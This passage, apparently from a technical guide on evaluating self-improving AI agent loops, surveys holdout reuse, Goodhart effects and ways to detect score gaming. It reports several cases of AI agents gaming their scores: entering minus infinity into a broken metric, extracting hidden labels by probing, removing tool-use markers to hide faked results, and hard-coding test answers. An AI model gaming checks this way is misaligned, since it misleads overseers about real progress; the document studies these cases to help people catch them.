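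About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass both checks by luck. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, but 500 such votes add up to an advantage of about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to explain the 63% accuracy. Because the holdout was used to choose the attributes, it could no longer give an unbiased score to the classifier built from them.

A proposer can do the same thing using only its scores. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt describe an attack on machine learning competitions, where entrants submit lists of answers to a hidden test. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 200 hidden yes-or-no cases and 100 random lists, the vote would score about 65% on the hidden cases and 50% on any others. An improvement loop could accidentally inflate its score in a similar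 way by combining many small prompt changes that each happened to help on the held-out set.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One defence is to reveal less. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the proposer and the held-out set. The proposer can see everything about the development cases. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

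1. It computes the candidate's average score on the development cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it reports the development score.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out score with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget, B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A candidate that does equally well on both sets therefore reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, all answers to m candidates are within τ of the truth until B candidates have overfitted. The number of held-out cases this requires is of the order of

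(ln(m/β) / τ²) × √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))

or the same expression with B in place of the square root, if that is smaller. Because m appears only inside logarithms, the number of candidates can grow enormously as long as few of them overfit.

The theorem's explicit formula requires about 69 million held-out cases to score 1,000 candidates, up to ten of which may overfit, to within five points with 95% confidence. About 2,100 would be enough if the candidates had been fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. In their experiment, a threshold of four points with 10,000 held-out examples stopped the overfitting on pure noise, and the procedure still found a good classifier when 20 attributes carried a real signal. With 200 cases in each set, though, a candidate with a true score of 70% would get scores more than four points apart on the two sets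 about 38% of the time by chance, and the shop would use up its budget on these chance differences.

The Ladder is simpler and closer to what a loop needs, since a loop mostly wants to know whether a candidate beats the best so far. Blum and Hardt designed it for competition leaderboards:

1. Score the new submission on the held-out set.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a margin, η, announce the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
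3. Otherwise, announce the old best score again.

With n cases and k submissions, the Ladder's announced best score is off by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No method can guarantee an error below about (log(k)/n)^(1/2). If the leaderboard announces exact scores instead, the attack above can push the error up to about √(k/n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes the attack's possible error ten times larger, but with 4,000 cases it raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%.

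The Ladder's proven bound is also loose. It requires about 40,000 cases to guarantee an error of at most ten points for 100 candidates. But the bias stayed small when Blum and Hardt used only 4,000 labels to test the Ladder against a version of the attack adapted to it. Each success raises the score that the next random submission must beat, so successes soon become rare and the attacker has few to combine.

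They also give a version in which the margin is calculated from the data, as one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one on the same cases. For a candidate that disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of 200 cases, the margin is 2.2 points. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent clears this margin about 16% of the time in a single fair comparison, so this version protects the held-out set better than it protects the incumbent from being replaced without a real improvement.

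The Ladder requires a candidate to beat the incumbent by a margin, whereas SEAL, the sealed audit described earlier, accepts candidates that score slightly below the incumbent. This slack lets accept-or-reject answers leak more about the hidden cases. Over 100 rounds, SEAL can produce any of 2^100 sequences of answers, while a Ladder rule with only five improvements can produce about 3.8 million. Fewer possible sequences mean fewer ways for the final agent to depend on the hidden cases. With 4,000 hidden cases, the standard worst-case bound on the error of the final score is about 9.6 points for SEAL and 5.1 for the Ladder. Slack lets through more good candidates, but a team that uses it should replace its hidden cases sooner because of the extra leakage.

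Parallel proposers can weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A loop with ten proposers should therefore compare all their candidates with one shared best score.

### Why competitors on Kaggle overfitted so little

Reusing a test set does much less harm in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, where entrants see a public score during the competition and a separate test set, used once, decides the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the same holds for ImageNet, an image recognition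 benchmark with 50,000 test images. After hundreds of published results on those images, the best models still did well on a newly collected test set.

Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors who use the public score only to check whether their latest entry is well above their previous best are, in effect, already following the Ladder rule. Consistent with this, when they recomputed the leaderboards of a Kaggle photo competition with the Ladder, using 1,785 usable submissions, the rankings barely changed. Among the original top ten, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the winner. So the Ladder does almost no harm in an honest competition.

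This may not carry over to agents, which can make far more attempts and may not share a human competitor's sense of what counts as cheating. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether it does, using Claude agents that developed machine learning models on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. An "explorer" agent tried many approaches and received a validation score for each. Another model then compressed the explorer's final strategy into a very short prompt, and a fresh agent had to rebuild the explorer's model using only that prompt and the training data.

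Prompts of 32 tokens, about two dozen words, reproduced most of the explorers' performance. A strategy that short can't contain many details of particular validation cases, so its gains are probably real. The explorers also did as well or better when told only whether each model beat the best so far.

The agents overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on a separate holdout. These gains disappeared when the strategy had to be conveyed in a short prompt. That test caught every exploiting checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the non-exploiting ones.

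What the agent can read seems to matter more than how often it asks for a score. In the main experiments by Bertran and colleagues, the validation cases were outside the agents' workspace. Codex hard-coded the Quran verses from its failure reports, though nobody had told it to win at all costs. Bertran and colleagues also had at least 5,000 validation examples per classification task, far more than most teams have. Their agents already knew the standard recipes for these tasks, which makes a good strategy easier to compress.

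The refund shop could borrow the compression test. It would summarise what is new in a winning prompt in two sentences, give a fresh model the summary, the old prompt and the returns policy, and check whether the prompt that model writes keeps the gain. The gain would remain if it came from an instruction such as "Look up the order before quoting a deadline", but not if it came from a list of decisions for particular test messages.

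### One holdout test after the search

The safest way to use a held-out set is to use it once. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) applies this rule in a protocol adapted from Karpathy's autoresearch for economic research. As in autoresearch, the agent follows written instructions and edits a single script, which a fixed evaluator scores. The evaluator also controls what data the script receives, and a log records every attempt and whether the loop kept it. After the search, the researcher scores the final script once on data that was never in the agent's workspace.

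The test problem was to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of the forecasters is famously hard to beat. The agent, Claude Code, had to find a way of tuning an existing statistical method using only past data. It searched on forecasts up to 2016 in three independent runs, with 661 experiments in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had ended. The table gives the size of the forecast errors relative to the simple average, so a figure below 1 beats it:

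| | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 3 looked better than Run 1 on the search data but did worse than the simple average on the holdout. Nobody could have known this from the search scores, which is a good reason for the final test.

The evidence for the two successes is weaker than it looks. With only 36 quarters in the holdout, neither run beat the simple average by a statistically significant amount. The language model may also have memorized economic data from after 2016, which no arrangement of files can prevent. Shin calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof. Anyone who now picks Run 2 because it did best on the holdout has used the holdout for selection, so its 0.811 probably slightly overstates its performance, an effect known as the winner's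 curse.

The log was also useful for showing how far the runs drifted from the assignment. The contract prohibited combining the tuning method with other methods, but it also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Run 3 stayed closest to the assignment and failed. Run 2 drifted furthest, replacing the method with a ranking of forecasters and a correction for the latest error. Without that correction, its holdout figure was 0.990, so most of the gain came from a change nobody had asked for.

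A shop can easily build new holdouts like this one from incoming customer messages, because messages that arrive after a session ends can't have influenced it. Staff can label a few hundred of these messages, score the session's final agent and the original incumbent on them once, and then move them to the development set for the next session.

### What no gate can promise

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on automated gates that applies even if the shop removes all the noise. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. No gate that always finishes and gives an answer can be both sound and complete for all possible programs.

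For any given gate, the proof constructs a candidate that defeats it. The incumbent is a program that always fails its task. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, which a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene makes possible. It then fails the task if the gate accepts it, which makes the gate unsound, and succeeds if the gate rejects it, which makes the gate incomplete.

The theorem still applies if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, or if it can use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to build the candidate that defeats the gate, but that candidate still exists. A gate can avoid this limit by giving up one of the two guarantees. For example, a gate that accepts only candidates with a mathematical proof of improvement is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem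 also doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

Both guarantees hold again if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the number of proposals is finite. The gate can then run every candidate. The trick in the proof no longer works because the candidate would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, and the gate takes longer than that.

But the guarantees then apply only to the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. In the version with six tasks, the true score counts every task the agent eventually gets right, and the bounded score counts only those it gets right before a timeout:

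| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow success fast and turns another slow success into a failure. The gate can't detect the loss because it already counted slow successes as failures. A refund agent with a ten-second limit could get worse in the same way if looking up an order takes twelve seconds and each new prompt skips the lookup for one more kind of request. This can happen without anyone cheating. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally re-evaluating with a longer time limit, which would reveal the drop from six to three.

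These results are about worst cases. The impossibility theorem treats a gate that errs on one strange program in a billion the same as one that errs every day, and real proposers rarely write prompts that simulate the gate. Moser and colleagues say that the first theorem nearly restates a known result in computability theory, and that useful gates remain possible in restricted settings. The chain is more relevant to working loops, but it shows only that such a decline can happen, not how often a real proposer would find one. It also leaves out updates that improve both scores and assumes that a slow right answer is worth as much as a fast one, which may not be true when a customer is waiting for a reply.

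### When deployment changes the test

A change that passes the gate on saved test cases can also do badly after deployment, because people change their behavior in response to the new agent. Suppose a candidate prompt grants small refunds without asking for a receipt. It scores well on saved messages because the honest customers in them get a faster answer. Once customers learn that they don't need a receipt, more people without one ask for refunds, and the saved messages no longer resemble the ones the agent receives.

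*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property "improvement fidelity", the degree to which gains on a proxy test remain gains and keep their order after deployment, for the changes that the loop proposes. The restriction to proposed changes matters because a test can be accurate overall but wrong about those changes. For example, a test might rank 100 versions of an agent correctly except for swapping two neighbours. Its average error is tiny, but if the loop keeps proposing to replace the better of those two with the worse one, the test will wrongly favour the change every time.

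One study covered 90 decisions in simulated games: 30 in each of two simple forms of poker and 30 in Melting Pot, a collection of games for several agents. Each decision offered a set of candidate changes and the option of changing nothing. In 51 of the 90 decisions, none of the options that scored best on the quick test were among the best after deployment. The other players' responses explain much of this mismatch. In a separate set of Leduc poker games, only 2.5% of apparent improvements turned out to be harmful when opponents had one step to adapt, compared with 51.7% when they had eight.

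Testing every candidate under realistic conditions is usually too expensive, so Wang and colleagues propose a method, PIVOT-KG, for choosing which ones to test:

1. Use past decisions to estimate how far the cheap test tends to be off for each kind of candidate, and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. For each untested candidate, calculate how much a realistic test would be expected to reduce regret per unit of cost. Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option.
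3. Run the most useful test, comparing that candidate with the incumbent under the same conditions, and update the estimates for all candidates.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then pick the best option, which may be the incumbent.

A candidate isn't worth testing if it is almost certainly bad or almost certainly the best, because the result wouldn't change the decision.

In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four realistic tests per decision, PIVOT-KG had an average regret of 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 for choosing the four tests at random. Part of this gain may come from the corrections learned in step 1, which the random method seems not to have used. At the main test budgets in the other experiments, PIVOT-KG clearly helped in Leduc poker, barely helped in Kuhn poker, and made no clear difference in Melting Pot or two earlier driving experiments. In one secondary Melting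 Pot condition, it did worse than random testing. All the experiments were simulations of game players and drivers, and none involved language model agents.

For the shop, the realistic test would be to let the candidate answer some real customers. Unlike the simulations, though, a trial on only 2% of customers will miss the response it was meant to measure, because too few people will see the lenient new prompt for word to spread. The shop therefore has to keep watching refund requests for weeks after a full release and be ready to bring back the old prompt.

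### When to stop

Each additional round gives the loop another chance to find a flaw in its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known curves of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, a model that scores answers, in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the first model's score peaked and then fell. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used judges without reasoning.

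*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses recent mathematical results to explain when selecting harder on a score lowers true quality. It treats the score as true quality plus an error. The effect of selection depends on which of the two has the heavier tail, meaning which more often takes extreme values. If quality does, the highest-scoring candidates are mostly good, and selecting harder keeps helping. As the error's tail becomes heavier, selecting harder becomes useless and then harmful, because more of the top scores belong to candidates with huge errors.

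A small example shows how this works. Suppose the true quality of candidates varies around the incumbent's with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the score measures it exactly, with one exception. One candidate in a hundred contains an exploit that makes it 20 points worse than the incumbent but gives it a score 30 points higher. The loop keeps the top scorer:

| Candidates tried | Average gain in score | Average change in true quality |
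|---|---|---|
| 5 | +7.0 | +4.5 |
| 10 | +9.8 | +5.0 |
| 20 | +13.1 | +4.0 |
| 50 | +18.7 | −1.1 |
| 100 | +23.6 | −8.1 |

The best stopping point is about ten candidates, or about 60 if only one candidate in a thousand contains the exploit. After ten candidates without an exploit, the shop could not tell whether the exploit was that rare.

Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing the tail of the error distribution, and people can't define true quality precisely enough to measure the error. They argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers should stop early, with a safety margin. Their mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, so their claim about the default is a judgement. They also don't say how large the margin should be. Developers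 can also notice a fall in quality without having predicted it, by tracking a guard measure.

The shop can combine both ideas by setting a maximum number of candidates before a session and using a guard measure during it. For the guard measure, staff grade replies from a few saved versions to the same 200 messages. If two versions disagree on 10% of the messages, a drop like the one between 10 and 50 candidates in the table would be nearly three standard errors, so staff would probably notice it. They should stop the session even if the score is still rising, and go back to the last version from before the drop.

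## Checking a finished run for gaming

Most loops plot the best score so far. That line can never get worse, and it will improve even if the scorer ignores the agent's work. Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, tested how agents respond to such a scorer. OpenAI coding agents were trying to lower a small language model's bits per byte in a loop modelled on autoresearch, and Saponati broke the loop's metric.

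In one experiment, the evaluation code returned a fixed number plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. GPT-5.5 noticed that results varied and began trying different random seeds, but no agent realised that the scores did not depend on its changes. Across 50 evaluations, noise alone would put the best score about 0.045 below the first on average, after three or four accepted changes, which would look like slow, real progress on a plot.

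In another experiment, the evaluation code always returned the same number. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex often detected that the metric was broken and tried to repair it. They then entered lower values themselves, which the loop accepted as new records. GPT-5.5 entered zero, then negative numbers, and finally minus infinity. The evaluation file was read-only, but the agents could edit the training script that passed the score on.

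Anyone who runs a loop can repeat the noise experiment as a control, using noise about as large as the real scorer's, to see how much of their own curve the noise reproduces. Another control is a proposer that makes random changes. In Saponati's loop, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than random choices of settings, even with a working metric.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

Real progress and gaming can occur in the same run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe an Anthropic project from 2026 in which nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

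PGR = (student's result − weak teacher's result) / (result with true labels − weak teacher's result)

A PGR of 0 means the strong student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on the true labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23 on a task that involved predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

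The researchers had removed the labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. They still found four ways to game the tasks:

- They used shortcuts in the data. The most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct. In coding, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right.
- They trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
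- They extracted test labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
- They wrote and ran unit tests for the coding solutions, which gave them the labels without using either model.

None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and gamed the score in the same ways.

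Extracting five labels takes only six submissions, one for a baseline and one for each changed prediction, and running unit tests takes none. The luckiest of 100 equally good seeds scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the luckiest of 10 about 1.5, so cutting the limit from 100 to 10 removes only about 40% of the inflation.

To find out how much of the progress was real, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and coding datasets, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn a strong enough signal from the larger model, so the original gain may still be real. Even so, a score of 0.97 on one dataset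 is a poor guide to how well the method will work elsewhere.

### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what happened to each proposal. Ganesan, an independent researcher, built an agent system and ran it on fourteen problems in October 2026. In each round, proposer agents take an existing solution, called the parent, and have up to about an hour to improve it. A separate loop can rewrite the system's prompts, tools and notes if the rewrite passes a gate.

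The system beat published results on four open problems in quantum information, but its original version produced every discovery, with important changes that Ganesan made by hand. The gate had tested only one change that the system wrote for itself, and it rejected that change. The change was a set of four lessons from earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. With these lessons, the score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on a held-out set, but the cost was 2.02 times as high, above the gate's limit of 1.5. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

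Ganesan also classified all 104 recorded proposer runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Beat the parent's score | 39 |
| Matched the parent's score | 58 |
| Scored below the parent | 2 |
| Produced no valid solution | 5 |

According to the agents' notebooks, at least ten of the 58 runs that matched the parent had submitted it essentially unchanged. Eight of the 39 apparent improvements came wholly or partly from faults in the scorer. In one task, which asked for the smallest possible model that adds ten-digit numbers, agents cut the parameter count from five to one by writing the other four parameters into the program as constants. If those eight runs are not counted as improvements, 31 of the 104 runs improved on their parent, or about 30%.

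A faulty score can also hide progress. In a later run, an agent set up a task about sorting networks, where fewer components are better, but entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 components scored 1.0 and the record of 180 scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. None of the system's checks detected the mistake. Scoring a few solutions whose ranking was already known would have revealed it before the run.

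### Two simpler cases

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In a side experiment, its task was to stop its language model from faking tool use, such as writing out results of tests it had never run. The scorer relied on markers that the agent's code added whenever the model actually used a tool. One version removed the markers, so the scorer could not detect the faked results, and it got a perfect score after two modifications. Another reached 1.67 out of 2 without gaming.

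*How an autonomous coding loop gamed its own validation* (Oak, 2026) reports a single anecdote, but it shows gaming develop step by step. A coding agent worked in a loop to improve a model that predicts the winners of tennis matches. The score was ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The loop scored every version on the same 942 matches.

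| Iterations | Main changes | Average gain per accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Separate settings for men's and women's tennis; features for playing surface and recent form | 0.0014 |
| 16–21 | Extra models for narrow groups of matches | 0.0016 |
| From 22 | Extra models for individual tournaments | 0.0069 |
| 30–33 | Hand-set corrections for particular tournaments and rounds | 0.0153 |

The score rose from 0.7454 to 0.7609 in the first eleven iterations and reached 0.8523 by the 33rd, when the model contained 122 corrections. After Oak moved the scoring code out of the agent's reach and removed the gaming, the score fell to 0.7449, slightly below the starting point. About 200 more iterations in cleaner loops raised it to 0.7611. Oak calls the first eleven iterations honest, but the loop had also selected those changes using the same matches, so some of their gain may have been luck.

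### Sudden jumps

The easiest warning sign to look for is a gain much larger than the earlier ones. An alarm set at five times the average early gain would have gone off at iteration 22 of the tennis loop, when the score rose by 0.0091, and again at iteration 30. It would also have gone off when Saponati's agents typed in zero or minus infinity.

This alarm would have missed iterations 16 to 21, when the tennis agent was already fitting small groups of test matches but gaining no more per step than before. Lowering the threshold to three times the average would not have helped. It would have flagged the first iteration, a sensible change that gained 0.0055 by giving men's and women's tennis separate settings.

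Real progress also often comes in jumps. Across six of the Infinity Machine's problems, only 16 of 47 scored proposals set a new record, and Ganesan describes the pattern as rare large steps between plateaus. In a later chip-design task, one proposal cut the energy per operation by 32%, from 188.2 to 128.8 femtojoules, and the new design's outputs were still exactly right. A jump is therefore a reason to read the change before accepting it, rather than reject it automatically. For changes to the system itself, Ganesan's gate holds any gain above 0.3 for a person to review.

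### A widening gap from the held-out score

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the difference between the optimised score and true quality the "proxy-quality gap". People can't measure true quality directly, so they usually compare the optimised score with a held-out one. Testing on new tennis matches would have exposed the 122 corrections, which were unrelated to how well anyone plays.

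But a wide gap can also be a false alarm. In the second study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, with held-out recordings of Quran recitation, Codex had a wider gap than Claude in every run. Lower scores are better here:

| Run | Optimised score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
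| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.543 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.071 |

Codex's third run had the best held-out score of all six, despite a wider gap than any Claude run. Its second run looks very bad because the program mistook one non-recitation recording for recitation. The held-out set had only two non-recitation recordings, so one mistake added a penalty of 0.5. Without the part of the score that penalizes such mistakes, Codex averaged 0.085 on the held-out recordings and Claude 0.121. Choosing the agent with the smaller gap would have meant choosing Claude, which was usually worse at the main task.

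The trend in the held-out score is a better guide than the gap between it and the optimised score. If the held-out score is still improving, a widening gap means only that some of the optimised gain is false. If it has stopped improving, the later rounds were at best wasted effort, and if it is getting worse, the team should go back to an earlier version.

A held-out set can also miss gaming. Wen and colleagues found that methods built on shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data also did well on held-out questions from harder sources, because the shortcuts worked there too. The best defence is to test on several different kinds of dataset, as Wen and colleagues did with the chat methods. The main results in *Darwin Godel Machine* pass a similar test, since an agent developed on one programming benchmark solved 28.9% of another, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

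Researchers can also use held-out tasks to count gaming directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive agents on 38 cases of writing GPU code, a kind of task the loop had not used for selection. Later agents gamed their scores in a smaller share of cases, so a long run of self-improvement does not always make gaming worse.

### Does the score still agree with experts?

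If the scorer itself is wrong, the optimised and held-out scores can rise together. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore recommends tracking how closely the score agrees with expert judgement. For the refund agent's clarity score, this could work as follows:

1. Before the first session, choose 200 customer messages that cover every kind of request, and keep that set fixed.
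2. Have the incumbent answer them. The judge scores the replies, and experienced staff rate the same replies without seeing the scores.
3. Calculate the correlation between the scores and the ratings.
4. After each session, repeat the procedure with the new agent and calculate how much the correlation has changed, with an uncertainty interval.

The shop should choose the statistic in advance, or people may keep trying others until one seems stable. If the correlation weakens while the score rises, Jarmak would stop using the score to accept changes until somebody finds the cause. The sample has to be fairly large, because a fall in correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 is about 1.9 standard errors with 100 replies and 2.7 with 200.

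The correlation can also fall because staff have become stricter, because the software has lost some ratings, or because the agent has really improved. If all the replies become good, they differ less in quality, so the judge's errors account for more of the variation in its scores. Halving the spread in quality would lower a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.35 even if the judge were as accurate as before. The shop should therefore compare the averages too. If the staff's ratings rise along with the judge's scores, the agent has probably improved, but if only the judge's scores rise, gaming is more likely.

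This check would have exposed Saponati's noisy metric, because random numbers don't correlate with anything. It would also have caught the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score, since anyone reading its logs could see that the model was still inventing results. When the Infinity Machine searched for planets in telescope data, the first scorer accepted glitches in brightness as planets. An astronomer checking a sample of the accepted claims would have noticed this. Under a stricter scorer, the same list of claims scored 30.5 points instead of 94.5.

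There is little practical evidence that tracking the correlation works. Jarmak built a similar check, which compares scores with whether code changes survive for 30 days, but has never run it on live data.

### Reading the changes

Comparing the first and last versions of the agent line by line would have caught several of these cases quickly. The tennis model's code named individual tournaments, and one correction applied to a single round in Adelaide, which Oak thinks affected about two matches. The Darwin Gödel Machine's change visibly deleted the markers. Comparing each proposal with its parent also shows whether it changed anything. If an unchanged proposal scores higher than its parent, the difference is a measurement of the scorer's noise.

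Reading the code can also raise false alarms. The Quran task involved a fixed set of 14 letter-name prefixes, so a program could reasonably list them all, even though a long list of constants looks like memorised answers. The opposite mistake is to accept a change because it has a plausible explanation. A separate model for each tennis tournament sounds reasonable because tournaments differ in climate and playing surface, but the model for Delray Beach had perhaps five matches to learn from. It helps to count how many test cases each special rule affects.

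The final version may also contain no trace of how the agent chose it. For example, a model trained with the luckiest of 100 seeds looks like any other. The submission log would show the many runs that differ only in their seed. It would also show pairs of submissions that differ in only one prediction, which Wen and colleagues' agents used to extract labels.

The agents' own notes are also worth reading. In two of the Infinity Machine's four gaming incidents, agents had described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. One agent wrote that extra credit came from "uncapped single events" and then submitted 240 of them.

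Long runs produce more text than a person can read, so people may use a language model to check them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could identify the commands that gamed the score in 169 transcripts of AI research runs, all of which contained gaming. The median transcript had 264 commands and over a million characters, but only one command that gamed the score. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 64.9 out of 100. F1 falls when a model misses a gaming command or flags a legitimate one.

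Agents rarely gamed their scores when the instructions prohibited it, so Li and colleagues had a language model insert gaming into 128 of the transcripts. Every transcript contained some gaming, so the results don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag a run that had none. A model's report is useful for deciding what to read first, but a report of no problems is weak evidence that a run is free of gaming.

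### Removing one change at a time

An ablation removes part of the agent and scores the agent again to measure how much that part contributes. In the chip-design task, two changes together cut the energy from 188.2 to 128.8 femtojoules. With only the first change, the energy was 144.6, so the first saved about 44 femtojoules and the second about 16.

If the score is faulty, an ablation on the same test can make gaming look valuable. Removing the tennis corrections would have lowered the score sharply, because they had been fitted to those matches. The shop should repeat the ablation on new cases, where removing a change that only games the score should lower it little or not at all.

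Ablations can also make useful changes look worthless. If two instructions both tell the refund agent to open the order record, removing either one may have no effect because the other still works. The shop would have to remove both to see their value. Small effects are easy to miss in a noisy test.

A related test is to keep a step but corrupt its output. If the refund agent has to open the order record before it replies, for example, the shop could swap in a different customer's record during a test and see whether the reply changes. If the reply stays the same, the agent may be opening the record only to satisfy the rule.

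The same approach can test whether self-improvement contributed anything. *Darwin Godel Machine* compared the full system with a version in which the part that writes the modifications stayed fixed. The fixed version improved at first, but its gains tapered off sooner. This difference is much better evidence for self-improvement than a rising curve alone, because the fixed version's curve also rose.

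### Questioning agents during the run

Researchers can also ask the agents what they are doing. To avoid influencing the run, they can put the questions to a copy of an agent's conversation. Two useful questions are what the agent's current goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition or leaderboard. A judge can then rate how well the agent's answers and actions match what the researchers wanted.

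In runs where several Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, this approach revealed gaming that a researcher had missed. One agent explained that it was submitting near-duplicates because only its best draw counted, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. The questions also revealed useful work in a run the researcher had dismissed.

Questions like these could have caught the seed-picking in the weak-to-strong project while it was happening. They would not have helped with Saponati's noisy metric, because those agents sincerely believed the scores were meaningful. Somebody also still has to look at what the agent did, because its answers can mislead. An agent can lie, so a reassuring answer proves little. If it says its goal is to raise the score, a false alarm is likely, since it may simply have been told to do that.

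### What a report of an improvement should contain

A report should let readers carry out these checks for themselves. Suppose that one session raises the refund agent's composite score from 76 to 81.5. The report might contain the following:

| Item | Refund agent's report |
|---|---|
| Every dimension | Correctness 80 → 81; clarity 80 → 80; speed 60 → 85; durable advice, not in the score, 90% → 82% of 200 replies |
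| Evaluation set | Version 7 of the cases, version 3 of the criteria, and the exact judge model and prompt; both agents ran on all of these |
| Candidates tried | 96, of which the loop accepted 7 |
| Rejected changes | 89: 70 scored no higher, 12 failed on fresh cases, 5 breached policy and 2 crashed |
| Violations found | 8 confirmed breaches, all in the 5 candidates rejected for them; none in the final agent over 500 cases |

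Speed accounts for 5 of the 5.5 points, correctness has hardly moved, and the advice has probably become less durable. Judged by the composite score alone, this would have looked like a clear success. Askarbekuly and colleagues adopted a similar rule after one wrong answer about a recording accounted for the whole difference between their two agents' average held-out scores.

Readers can use the version numbers to check whether the two scores are comparable. Jarmak also recommends recording the agent, the test and the computing environment for every decision. If a test didn't run properly, the record should list the result as "indeterminate" instead of as a failure. The record should also include retries, because an agent that passed on the fifth attempt may only have been lucky.

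Readers need the number of candidates to judge how much of the winning score could be luck. The count should include random seeds and abandoned runs; otherwise a team could try 100 seeds and report a single candidate. The rejected changes show what the loop was trying to do and why it failed. In the Infinity Machine's case, the one rejected rewrite shows that self-improvement had not produced the discoveries.

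The report should describe each violation, how the shop looked for it and what happened to the score afterwards. If a violation affected a result that the shop kept, the report should show the result with and without it, as CoEvoBench does for its 22 runs with violations. If the shop found no violations, the report should also give the number of cases checked. Even if the check catches every violation, finding none in 500 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.
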